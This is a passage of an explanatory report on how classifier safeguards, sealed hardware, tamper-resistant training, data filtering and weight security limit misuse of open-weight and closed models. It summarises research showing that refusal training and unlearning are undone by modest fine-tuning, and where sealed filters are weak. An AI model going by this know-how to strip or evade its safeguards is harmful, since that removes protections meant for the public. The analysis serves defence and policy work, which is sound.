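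Cost is also a shrinking barrier. The strongest models with published weights in late October 2026 were GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which both scored 32 on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026), against 58 for the leading closed model. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion weights, so it should need roughly the same eight chips as GLM-5.2, half as many as one copy of Kimi K3. Lambert, whose argument in April had relied on the cost of computing, wrote in August that models with strong hacking abilities were getting smaller and easier to modify and run, potentially without safeguards. Some open-weight models already run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. These models are much less capable, but their users face no hardware barrier.

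### One capable team and everyone else

Counting the people who can afford to run a model also misses how they can help each other. Tse and colleagues divide those who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users don't modify weights. They rely on existing software and on jailbreaks and bypass tools that other people have published.
- Skilled developers have the use of a single server and can apply publicly available methods for retraining or editing a model.
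- Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build it into larger systems.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

A hosting company can try to admit only some of these people, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives all four tiers access at once. Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between tiers matters most. An ordinary user can leave out a separate classifier but cannot undo refusal training in a huge model. A professional team can undo it once and publish the altered version for anyone to download. Lambert points out that retraining a model with more than a trillion weights is complex. That limits how many teams can do it, but users need only one team to publish an altered version.

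Once someone republishes an altered model, others don't need the skill to alter it themselves, but they still need the hardware to run it. An altered copy of Kimi K3 is as large as the original, so an ordinary user can't run it at home either. Tse and colleagues expect the added risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The four-tier argument therefore holds fully for models that fit on a personal computer, but only in part for the largest ones.

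For those, the team would have to host the altered model as well. Sharing the cost makes this less of an obstacle. If 100 people split a $1,600-a-day installation, each pays $16 a day. Criminals have already sold access to unfiltered models in this way. In 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that a seller on a hacking forum was offering WormGPT, a chatbot reportedly built on the open-weight model GPT-J, to people who wanted to write fraudulent emails. WormGPT was weak by today's standards, but sellers could offer a stronger model in the same way.

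Such a service is easier to find than a private installation, since it has to advertise and take payment. The police can shut it down, as they do with other criminal services, but they can't recall the weights, so the seller or a competitor can start again on other machines.

### Hosts as a point of control

If large models need expensive hardware, a government could regulate the companies that run them instead of trying to control the weights. These companies are few and easy to identify, and they have customers, bank accounts and reputations to lose. For example, Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean were ready to host Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot released it, according to 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*.

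Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. In *You Can't Export Control the Future* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research institute, argues that the debate pays too much attention to chips and too little to the cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools through which people use AI. Tse and colleagues conclude that, after release, the main remaining levers are customer identity checks and usage monitoring by the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them.

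Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration was weighing a blunter measure, an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other technology companies and organisations had signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

Such an order would make US hosts drop Chinese models rather than filter requests to them. A host that dropped Kimi K3 would cut off its harmless customers along with the harmful ones, and the order would not cover a US model with equally dangerous abilities. A rule that required a filter for any model above some level of dangerous capability, wherever it came from, would fit the problem better. Classifiers would then check more of the harmful requests, and hosts would gain no advantage by not paying for a filter.

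Developers could also require filtering in their licences. Moonshot already imposes extra terms on companies that sell access to Kimi K3 above a certain revenue or number of users, according to 快刀青衣, and a developer could add a filtering requirement to terms like these. A hosting company with lawyers and investors would probably comply. The developer would lose some business, since hosts could choose a competitor's model without that requirement.

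National borders limit control over hosts. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), Lambert argues that a ban in the United States would do little unless China had one too, because a malicious person could easily keep using the banned model. Requiring hosts to filter has the same problem, since a customer in one country can buy access from a host in another. A common rule among the countries with most of the world's AI chips would leave fewer hosts outside the rule, but Lambert thinks a global agreement is not close.

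Lambert also doubts that hosted services are as safe as their defenders suppose. He notes that people keep jailbreaking them, and that a group on Discord got unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was offering it only to a small set of testers. These are fair reasons not to treat hosting as a guarantee of safety, though a host can still ban the intruders it finds.

Rented hardware is the hardest case for any rule about hosts. Vast.ai's customers choose the software, so they decide whether a filter runs. A rental company could not easily screen for dangerous requests without reading everything that passes through its customers' servers, including medical and commercial data that they may have rented the servers to protect. It could check the identity of anyone renting 16 powerful chips and keep a record in case investigators need it later. But a customer making dangerous requests would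 look the same as the thousands of businesses that rent such servers for ordinary work, and the company would not know what he asked the model.

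## Can a safeguard be made to travel with the weights?

A host can leave a classifier out because the weights work without it. A developer could try to change that by locking the weights so that they run only with the classifier, but this can work only if the person running the model cannot read the weights. The developer could also train the protection into the weights. That protection remains when the weights are published, but people can often undo it with very little further training.

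### Sealed processors

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that not even the machine's administrators can read, which is called confidential computing. Companies can use it to keep a cloud provider from reading their data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) also covers using it to protect a model's weights, so that a developer can install the model on a customer's premises without revealing them.

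NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how this works on the company's AI chips. NVIDIA presents it as a way to protect a developer's intellectual property and a customer's data, but the same procedure could tie a filter to a model:

1. The developer packs the operating system, the inference software and the filter into one virtual machine image, a file that holds a complete software system. It encrypts the weights and gives the customer both files.
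2. The customer starts the image on an approved machine. The processor encrypts the memory that the image uses, so the customer's administrators see only scrambled data.
3. The processor computes a measurement of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the measurement with a key built into the hardware.
4. A key-release service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one that the developer approved.
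5. If they match, the service sends the decryption key into the sealed area. The software there decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

Let $c$ be the code that the customer starts, $H(c)$ its measurement and $m^{*}$ the approved measurement. The service releases the key only if the signature is valid and

$$H(c) = m^{*}.$$

A customer who deletes the filter changes $c$. The measurement no longer matches, and the weights stay encrypted.

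The filter has to be inside the image for this to work. In NVIDIA's design, the customer's side runs the gateway that passes requests to the model, so the customer could bypass a filter placed there. The image must also ignore any outside setting that turns the filter off, because changing that setting would not change the measurement.

Researchers have worked out several variants. In *Tessera* (2026), designed for smaller devices, the developer encrypts the key for one particular device and attaches the fingerprint of one approved application. If a different application requests the weights, the device stops loading them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses sealed hardware to run safety tests on a model. The sealed program must first prove what code it is running, and the developer checks this proof before encrypting the model for that program. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026)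 proposes licensing weights to a single device so the buyer can't move them to another.

Companies already sell sealed models. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use the technology to protect model weights on business customers' premises, and Deepgram does the same for its speech models. Cohere offers a sealed service called Model Vault Encrypted, which uses an Intel service to check the attestation, the signed proof of the code (Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains the design). These products protect the weights and the customer's data. A developer could use the same technology to bind a filter to its model.

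### What sealing costs and what it assumes

Sealing used to be impractical for large models. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that early sealed areas had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer processors can seal an entire virtual machine. NVIDIA says that its sealed chips reach up to 98% of normal speed. That is a vendor's best case, but a bank that can't send its data to an outside service would probably accept a much larger slowdown. The H200, B200 and B300 chips used to run Kimi K3 all belong to chip families that support sealing, so a host of a very large model may already have the hardware.

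According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), training a model inside sealed hardware is harder than running one there, because training needs bigger changes to the infrastructure and the sealing makes errors more difficult for engineers to find and fix.

Methods that rely on mathematics alone are still too slow. In principle, a computer could run a model while its weights stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that these techniques cannot yet handle AI inference at the required scale and speed. Proving cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular answer slows inference by several orders of magnitude. *Beyond the Binary* mentions Deep-Lock, which would encrypt a model's parameters so that only people with a key could modify it, and describes such methods as promising but early-stage.

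The hardware therefore has to resist attacks by the person who owns it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what the design does not protect against, including physical attacks on the machine and side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing or power use. The design also does not protect against faulty inference code inside the sealed area or a dishonest administrator at the key-release service. These gaps are tolerable when the aim is to keep a cloud company's staff away from a customer's data, but more serious when the aim is to restrain the customer, who may have the machine in his own building and as much time as he likes. The check also depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret, since anyone who obtained it could forge the proof. An attacker needs to succeed only once, because weights that leave the sealed area can run on any machine without the filter.

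A sealed filter also lacks the monitoring that supports a hosted one, because in NVIDIA's design the developer doesn't see the customer's requests or the model's answers. The developer could have the image report flagged requests, but many customers buy a sealed model to keep their requests private.

However, the developer keeps some control through the key. After fixing a weakness in the filter, the developer could approve only the new image, and the old one would get no key the next time it started. The customer might then try to restore an older version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports work that adds protection against such rollbacks, along with a trusted clock and a secure way to move a sealed program between machines. The additions take about 750 lines of code and interrupt the service for 10 milliseconds during an update.

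### Keeping part of the model back

A developer could also release most of a model and keep the rest on its own server. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. The user's computer could run the lower layers and send the result to the developer, whose server would run the remaining layers and return the next token. The developer could then run a probe on everything that arrives and stop replying when the probe's score is too high.

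This design needs a working connection for every token. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a simple version produces at most 20 tokens a second, however fast the user's chips are. The developer also has to keep the server running for as long as anyone uses the model. The layers kept on the server must be hard to replace, since a user who could train substitutes with little compute would have a complete model without the probe.

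Other designs put the secret part in a sealed area on the user's device, which removes the need for a constant connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes one such design, TBNet, which divides a model into an ordinary branch and a sealed one. Information passes only from the ordinary branch to the sealed one, so a user who copies the ordinary branch gets only part of the model.

*Amulet* (2025) is designed for devices that have a sealed processor but an ordinary graphics chip. The sealed processor decrypts the weights, disguises them mathematically and passes them to the graphics chip. The chip does most of the arithmetic on the disguised numbers, and the sealed processor removes the disguise from the results. According to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), an earlier design that split the work between the two processors gave the ordinary one the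 real weights, so it protected the user's data but not the model.

### Why a sealed model is not an open-weight model

All of these designs depend on keeping some or all of the weights secret. Anyone who could read all the weights could run them elsewhere without the filter, so the developer can't let people read all the weights and still keep the filter bound to the model.

Letting anyone download the encrypted file doesn't change this, because the file is useless without the key. NVIDIA also treats a sealed model as an alternative to open weights. It says that a hosted service protects the developer's property and open weights protect the customer's data, and it recommends sealed hardware to companies that want both.

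A sealed model keeps some advantages of openness. The customer's data stay on its own machines, and the customer can't lose the model because a cloud service changes its terms, though the developer might still withhold the key. But Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work needs direct access to the parameters, and that open weights make it easier to adapt a model to languages its developer neglected. With a sealed model, people can do this research and adaptation only if the approved software allows it.

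In the three-premise argument, the host decided which programs ran. Sealed hardware gives that decision to the developer instead of the machine's owner, so the filter works much as it does on the developer's own service. Sealing therefore extends classifier safeguards to machines the developer doesn't own, but not to published weights.

The restriction could instead come from the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses FlexHEG, a proposal to build enforceable rules into AI hardware. Such a chip might be able to block a published model from running without a filter, but the same weights would still run on ordinary chips that people already own.

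### Trained refusal

If a model's weights are public, any remaining protection has to be in the weights. The most common kind is refusal training, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it survives when people modify a model. The study applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, trying up to 40 settings for each combination of model and method. A grader then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how fully and convincingly the model complied.

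All 21 models reached a score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, while losing no more than a tenth of their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The limit on that loss matters because a badly damaged model may comply with every request without giving useful answers. When the researchers dropped the limit, one model with 8 billion weights saw its MMLU-Pro score fall from 59% to 18%.

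Larger models did no better. After further training on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. Training on harmless data also made many models more compliant, so a company that adapts a model for its own business may accidentally weaken its refusals.

### Tamper-resistant training

In tamper-resistant training, developers simulate an attacker's changes during safety training and try to adjust the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. One such method, TAR, lowered the worst score of Llama 3 8B by 0.12 in the TamperBench tests. But it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer would be unlikely to release a model that had lost so much ability.

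Another method, Booster, did well against a weak attack. On Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, it lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker was limited to 64 steps of further training and only 2% of the data was harmful. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of text.) But against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every model and setting. Booster may help against accidental damage or a half-hearted attempt, but a determined attacker would keep training past 64 steps.

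The developers of these methods often report much better results. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined several cases and found that such defences are very hard to test properly and that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are. They recommend that researchers limit their claims to narrow, clearly defined and carefully tested threats. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but in other researchers' tests the best methods withstand several hundred.

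This is partly because a defender tests the attacks they think of, while an attacker can keep looking for one that works. A defence that withstands ten attacks may fail against an eleventh, or against one of the same ten with different settings. Hossain and colleagues reduced this problem by searching many settings for each attack, but their scores are still lower bounds on what a more inventive attacker could achieve.

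Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, has similar weaknesses. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, probably because the knowledge remains in the weights and the further training makes it accessible again. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them sufficiently burdensome.

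In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain, the study's lead researcher, said today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla added that open-weight models remain essential for research and accountability, and that closed models may have the same weaknesses. But the developer of a closed model can prevent outsiders from changing its weights.

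### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by never teaching the model that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed texts related to biological threats from the training data.

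Their filter worked in two stages, like some of the classifiers that screen live traffic. A simple program searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". More than 90% passed, and a small language model trained to recognise relevant biology checked the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every document flagged by the word list, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

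This also uses classifiers, but it happens before the model exists, when the developer still controls all the computers and software, so nobody who downloads the weights can skip it.

The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They first had to remove many questions, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored much lower than a model trained on unfiltered data, with no visible loss on unrelated subjects.

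The researchers then trained the filtered models on the removed material. The protection lasted through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best earlier methods withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not weaken the protection, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

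Ten thousand steps of further training is still not much, since it took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $150 at the rental prices mentioned earlier. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run several thousand. They expect finding good data to be harder. The benchmark and texts they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. So filtering mainly protects against people who don't already have the expertise or the documents, including the novices whom many safety cases are about, but not against a well-funded laboratory.

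The result may not hold for the strongest models. The models in the study were small and weak for their size, had no training as chat assistants, and answered test questions instead of helping with real tasks. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also consider it an open question whether filtering works in fields where harmful and useful knowledge are closely related, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent general behaviour such as writing abusive text, probably because that requires no specialist knowledge.

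### Modules that the developer can remove

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with a good use for it. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from the public. The developer could train one model with the virology and one without, but training a frontier model twice is very expensive.

Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, with an independent colleague, have proposed a cheaper method called GRAM. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer of a network, one for each sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the layer's main block, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules and $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, the output is

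$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a part that is switched on and 0 for one that is off. The main block is always on. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, and the rest of the network learns from it only part of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and the developer can remove it by setting one $m_i$ to 0.

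The researchers measured the results with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 for a subject means that the model does as well on that subject as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. The table shows the results for a small model with 26 million weights, trained on children's stories. Story topics stood in for dangerous subjects. The last column gives the ratio after 75 steps of further training on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

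| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, one training run | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, a separate model for each set of topics | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did about as well as filtering, whereas further training almost completely reversed the unlearning. The researchers suspect that the ratio was as high as 0.77 for a topic the model was not supposed to learn because most of a small model's skill in any subject is general knowledge of the language, which it can learn from other texts. Consistent with this, the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

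They also trained models with 800 million weights on real texts, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM again resisted further training about as well as filtering did, this time with about 500,000 tokens of further training per subject. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many tokens, and Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover part of the knowledge, even from filtered models.

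GRAM has an advantage when the labels on the training data are incomplete, as they would be in practice. With half the labels missing, a filtered model learned much of the forbidden material from the unlabelled texts and reached a ratio of 0.85. GRAM's ratio was only 0.60, apparently because the module that had specialised in a subject also absorbed most of what the model learned about it from the unlabelled texts.

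On a hosted service, the developer could switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories. Like a classifier, this control depends on the host, because anyone who has the whole model can set $m_i$ back to 1 and fully restore the ability. Before an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules from the file. The published model would then resemble a filtered one, and the developer could keep the complete version for its own customers. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method at the scale of leading models, or checked whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant weakens the separation.

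### Supplying the missing knowledge at run time

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the user puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well with the abstracts. AI agents that search the web get information in much the same way, so leaving a subject out of the training data doesn't prevent a model from working with documents about it.

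Models that had undergone circuit breaking often failed to answer even when given the abstract, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the broadest protection in the study. But none of the models withstood further training combined with access to the supplied documents.

How much this matters depends on what the user lacks. If a web search can find the dangerous information, the user could read it without the model, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little. It may add more if the user has the documents but can't understand or apply them, since a capable model can explain a paper it has never seen. Filtering removes facts from the weights but leaves most of the general ability to read and reason, which people also want for harmless purposes.

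## Why classifier safeguards are worth no more than the security of the weights

Anyone who gets a closed model's weights can host the model without its classifier, just as the user of an open-weight model can. The classifier's protection therefore depends on weight security, the measures that stop outsiders from stealing the weights and insiders from leaking them.

### Release, leak and theft

Weights are released when the developer deliberately publishes them. They leak when someone the developer trusted with a copy passes it on without permission. They are stolen when someone with no permission to have a copy gets one by breaking into the systems of the developer or a hosting partner, or by recruiting an employee.

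| | Release | Leak | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Usually anyone, once the leaker posts them | The thief, and whoever the thief shares them with |
| Whether the developer knows | Yes, and it picks the date | Usually within days, because the copies are public | Perhaps never, because the original files stay in place |
| Whether copies spread | Yes | Yes | Only if the thief shares them or loses control of them |
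| What the developer prepared for | Use without any filter | Use by a few trusted parties | Use behind its own classifiers |

The factor in the last row affects how dangerous a stolen model is. A developer that plans to release a model's weights can test modified versions first and leave hazardous subjects out of the training data. A developer that plans to host the model has less reason to do either, since it expects its classifiers to be running. A stolen model may therefore be more dangerous than an equally capable one that its developer planned to release.

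The leak of Meta's LLaMA shows how quickly restricted access can end. Meta announced this family of language models, with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. By 10 March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had published free software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the ones on people's own machines. LLaMA had no classifier and was weak by today's standards, so the leak probably did little to help anyone cause serious harm. A similar leak of a more dangerous model would undo the developer's whole plan for controlling access just as quickly.

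In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion weights, called Miqu, to Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file to whoever received it. Despite the watermark, users soon converted the file to a standard format so that they could train it further, and Mensch only suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

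Both models apparently leaked through people the developer had given them to. Developers of the strongest closed models now share weights with far fewer parties, but the weights could also leak from any cloud partner or customer with a copy on its own premises.

### Break-ins that did not reach the weights

No theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to be publicly known. This is only modest evidence that none happened, because a thief copies the files and leaves the originals in place. The developer may not notice, and if it did, it might not announce the theft. In the known incidents of 2026, someone got inside an AI company but, as far as the company could tell, didn't take the weights.

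In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. The agents got in through ordinary software that Anthropic buys for administration, sales, human resources and IT. They reached pay records, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said that the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that it shut off their access on the day Cathedral reported the intrusion. It also accused Cathedral of overstating what the findings meant for national security.

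The break-in suggests that Anthropic keeps its weights well apart from its office software. But Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, so the test doesn't show how far a thief with the same initial access would have got. Staff messages and meeting transcripts would also help a thief plan the next step, for instance by showing which employees work with the weights.

The other case involved an insider. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in one of its conference rooms. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer nine days later. According to the criminal complaint, the engineer had no authority to enter the room, but security cameras recorded them near it about half a dozen times. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication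 that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't state the purpose of the recordings.

Attackers also target companies that host models for others. Fireworks AI, which offered Kimi K3 on the day of its release, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a well-known, financially motivated criminal group carried out the first and stole billing information and access credentials. In the second, intruders attacked a cloud provider that rented machines to Fireworks, used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, and obtained customer data that included "datasets and other AI-related data". A company that hosts open-weight models loses little if the weights are stolen, but a developer that lets a partner host its closed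 model relies on the security of that partner and its suppliers.

### How the chance of theft limits a classifier

Suppose that an unguarded model would give a malicious user an uplift of $U$, which is how much it helps him beyond what he could do without it. Let $e$ be the share of that uplift which the host's safeguards take away, and $p$ the chance that he obtains the weights. With probability $1-p$ he has to use the hosted model, and gets only $(1-e)U$. With probability $p$ he runs the weights without a classifier and gets all of $U$. His expected uplift is

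$$(1-p)(1-e)U + pU.$$

The second term doesn't contain $e$, so improving the classifier can't reduce it. Even a perfect classifier, with $e = 1$, leaves an expected uplift of $pU$.

The same expression can be written as

$$U - e(1-p)U,$$

which shows what the classifier is worth. It takes away $e(1-p)U$, and since $e$ is at most 1, this can never be more than $(1-p)U$. If the weights are certain to reach the malicious user, $p$ is 1 and the classifier takes away nothing. That is the case of an open-weight model.

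The table gives the expected uplift for several values of $e$ and $p$. All the numbers are invented, with $U$ set at 100.

| Classifier | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($e = 0$) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Good ($e = 0.95$) | 5 | 9.75 | 24 | 100 |
| Better ($e = 0.99$) | 1 | 5.95 | 20.8 | 100 |
| Perfect ($e = 1$) | 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

If a developer has a good classifier ($e = 0.95$) and a one-in-five chance of losing the weights to a malicious user ($p = 0.2$), the expected uplift is 24. Raising $e$ to 0.99 would be a great technical achievement and would stop four-fifths of what still gets past the classifier, but it would reduce the expected uplift only to 20.8. Cutting $p$ to 0.05 instead would reduce it to 9.75.

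At these values, raising $e$ by one percentage point is worth 0.8 points and lowering $p$ by one is worth 0.95, which is nearly the same. But security has more room to improve, because $p$ can still fall by twenty points while $e$ can rise by only five.

The top row of the table shows that the value of securing the weights also depends on having a classifier. Without one, keeping the weights secret does nothing against misuse, because a malicious user can get the full uplift from the hosted service. A company that spent heavily on guarding its weights but sold unfiltered access to anyone would have wasted much of that money, at least with respect to misuse.

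Lowering $U$ helps in every case. If the developer leaves hazardous knowledge out of the training data and this reduces $U$ from 100 to 60, the expected uplift in the example falls from 24 to 14.4. The reduction still applies if someone steals the weights, at least until the thief trains the knowledge back in.

The chance $p$ also grows with the number of copies. Suppose that a developer and three cloud partners each hold the weights, and that each has an independent 5% chance of losing them. The chance that at least one of them does is

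$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19.$$

The same calculation applies to one company that has a 5% chance of losing the weights in each of four years. Retiring an old model doesn't stop this risk from growing unless the company also deletes the weights or moves them somewhere much safer.

The formula is a simplification. It gives the thief all of $U$, although he has to pay for hardware and may have to undo the model's refusal training. It also uses a single $p$ for everyone, although an intelligence service and a lone novice have very different chances of getting the weights.

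### Why Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers both

Anthropic acts on this dependence in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which voluntarily commits the company to stricter precautions for more dangerous models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which includes classifiers, and a security standard, which covers the weights. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, it explained that someone who obtained the weights could use the model without the deployment protections.

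The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold of dangerous capability only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. The rule covers storage because a model exists as a file even before customers can use it. Classifiers that screen customers' requests do not protect that file, so security is its only protection.

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to protect the weights (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would no longer have standing access to them. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm it with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. The company also planned to plant fake weights to detect anyone who opened them, and to sweep its offices for hidden listening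 devices.

ASL-3 also relies on the size of the weights to make them slower to steal. When Anthropic introduced the standard, it began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which gives the developer more time to notice a theft. Kimi K3's weights, which are public, total 1.4 terabytes and would take about 39 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second, or 16 days at 1 megabyte a second. The limit works less well for small models, since the 54 gigabytes of Gemma 3 27B would take only an hour and a half at the faster rate.

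The ASL-3 security standard was never meant to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, eight days before putting ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The standard therefore isn't designed to reduce the part of $p$ that comes from these insiders, who might well include an engineer who plants a recorder in a conference room.

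Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. It now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and risk reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. To really quantify misuse, a risk report would need some estimate of $p$ as well as the classifiers' test results, and $p$ is much harder to measure. Anthropic can pay people to attack its classifiers thousands of times and count the successes, but nobody can run a similar test of how often an intelligence service would succeed in stealing the weights.

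### RAND's five security levels

Security specialists usually describe which attackers a company could stop instead of giving a probability. The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It lists 38 ways to attack a company for its weights, sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and estimates which attacks each class could carry out. It then defines five security levels (SLs), each matched to the strongest class of attacker it would probably stop, and suggests protections for each level.

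| Level | Whom it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
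| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company that met SL3 would probably keep out the novices its classifiers are supposed to stop, since a novice with $30,000 can't mount a million-dollar break-in. Novices would get the weights only if someone more capable took them first and passed them on. Anthropic's ASL-3 seems to fall somewhat short of SL3, because SL3 covers insiders and ASL-3 doesn't cover sophisticated ones.

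The scale measures attackers in people, time and money, and AI is changing what attackers can do with them. Cathedral was only a few months old when its agents got into Anthropic's office systems in under 12 hours. A small group with good agents may soon be able to mount an attack that RAND's table would have assigned to a much larger group. IFP, a US think tank, gives this, along with the threat from states, as a reason to hurry in its proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. If the proposal is right, a company that doesn't improve its security will see its $p$ rise each year.

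The first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026 and defines SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Current practice is some way from that, even though a state would spend a billion dollars to get the weights. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though they will probably confine them to data centres over time.

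*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to training methods. These are harder to guard than weights because they are spread over code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give one away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A hidden microphone could record a discussion of how to train a better model, but it couldn't copy a terabyte of weights. A rival that learned the methods could train its own model, and the original developer couldn't control whether that model had a classifier.

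### Anthropic delays a training run

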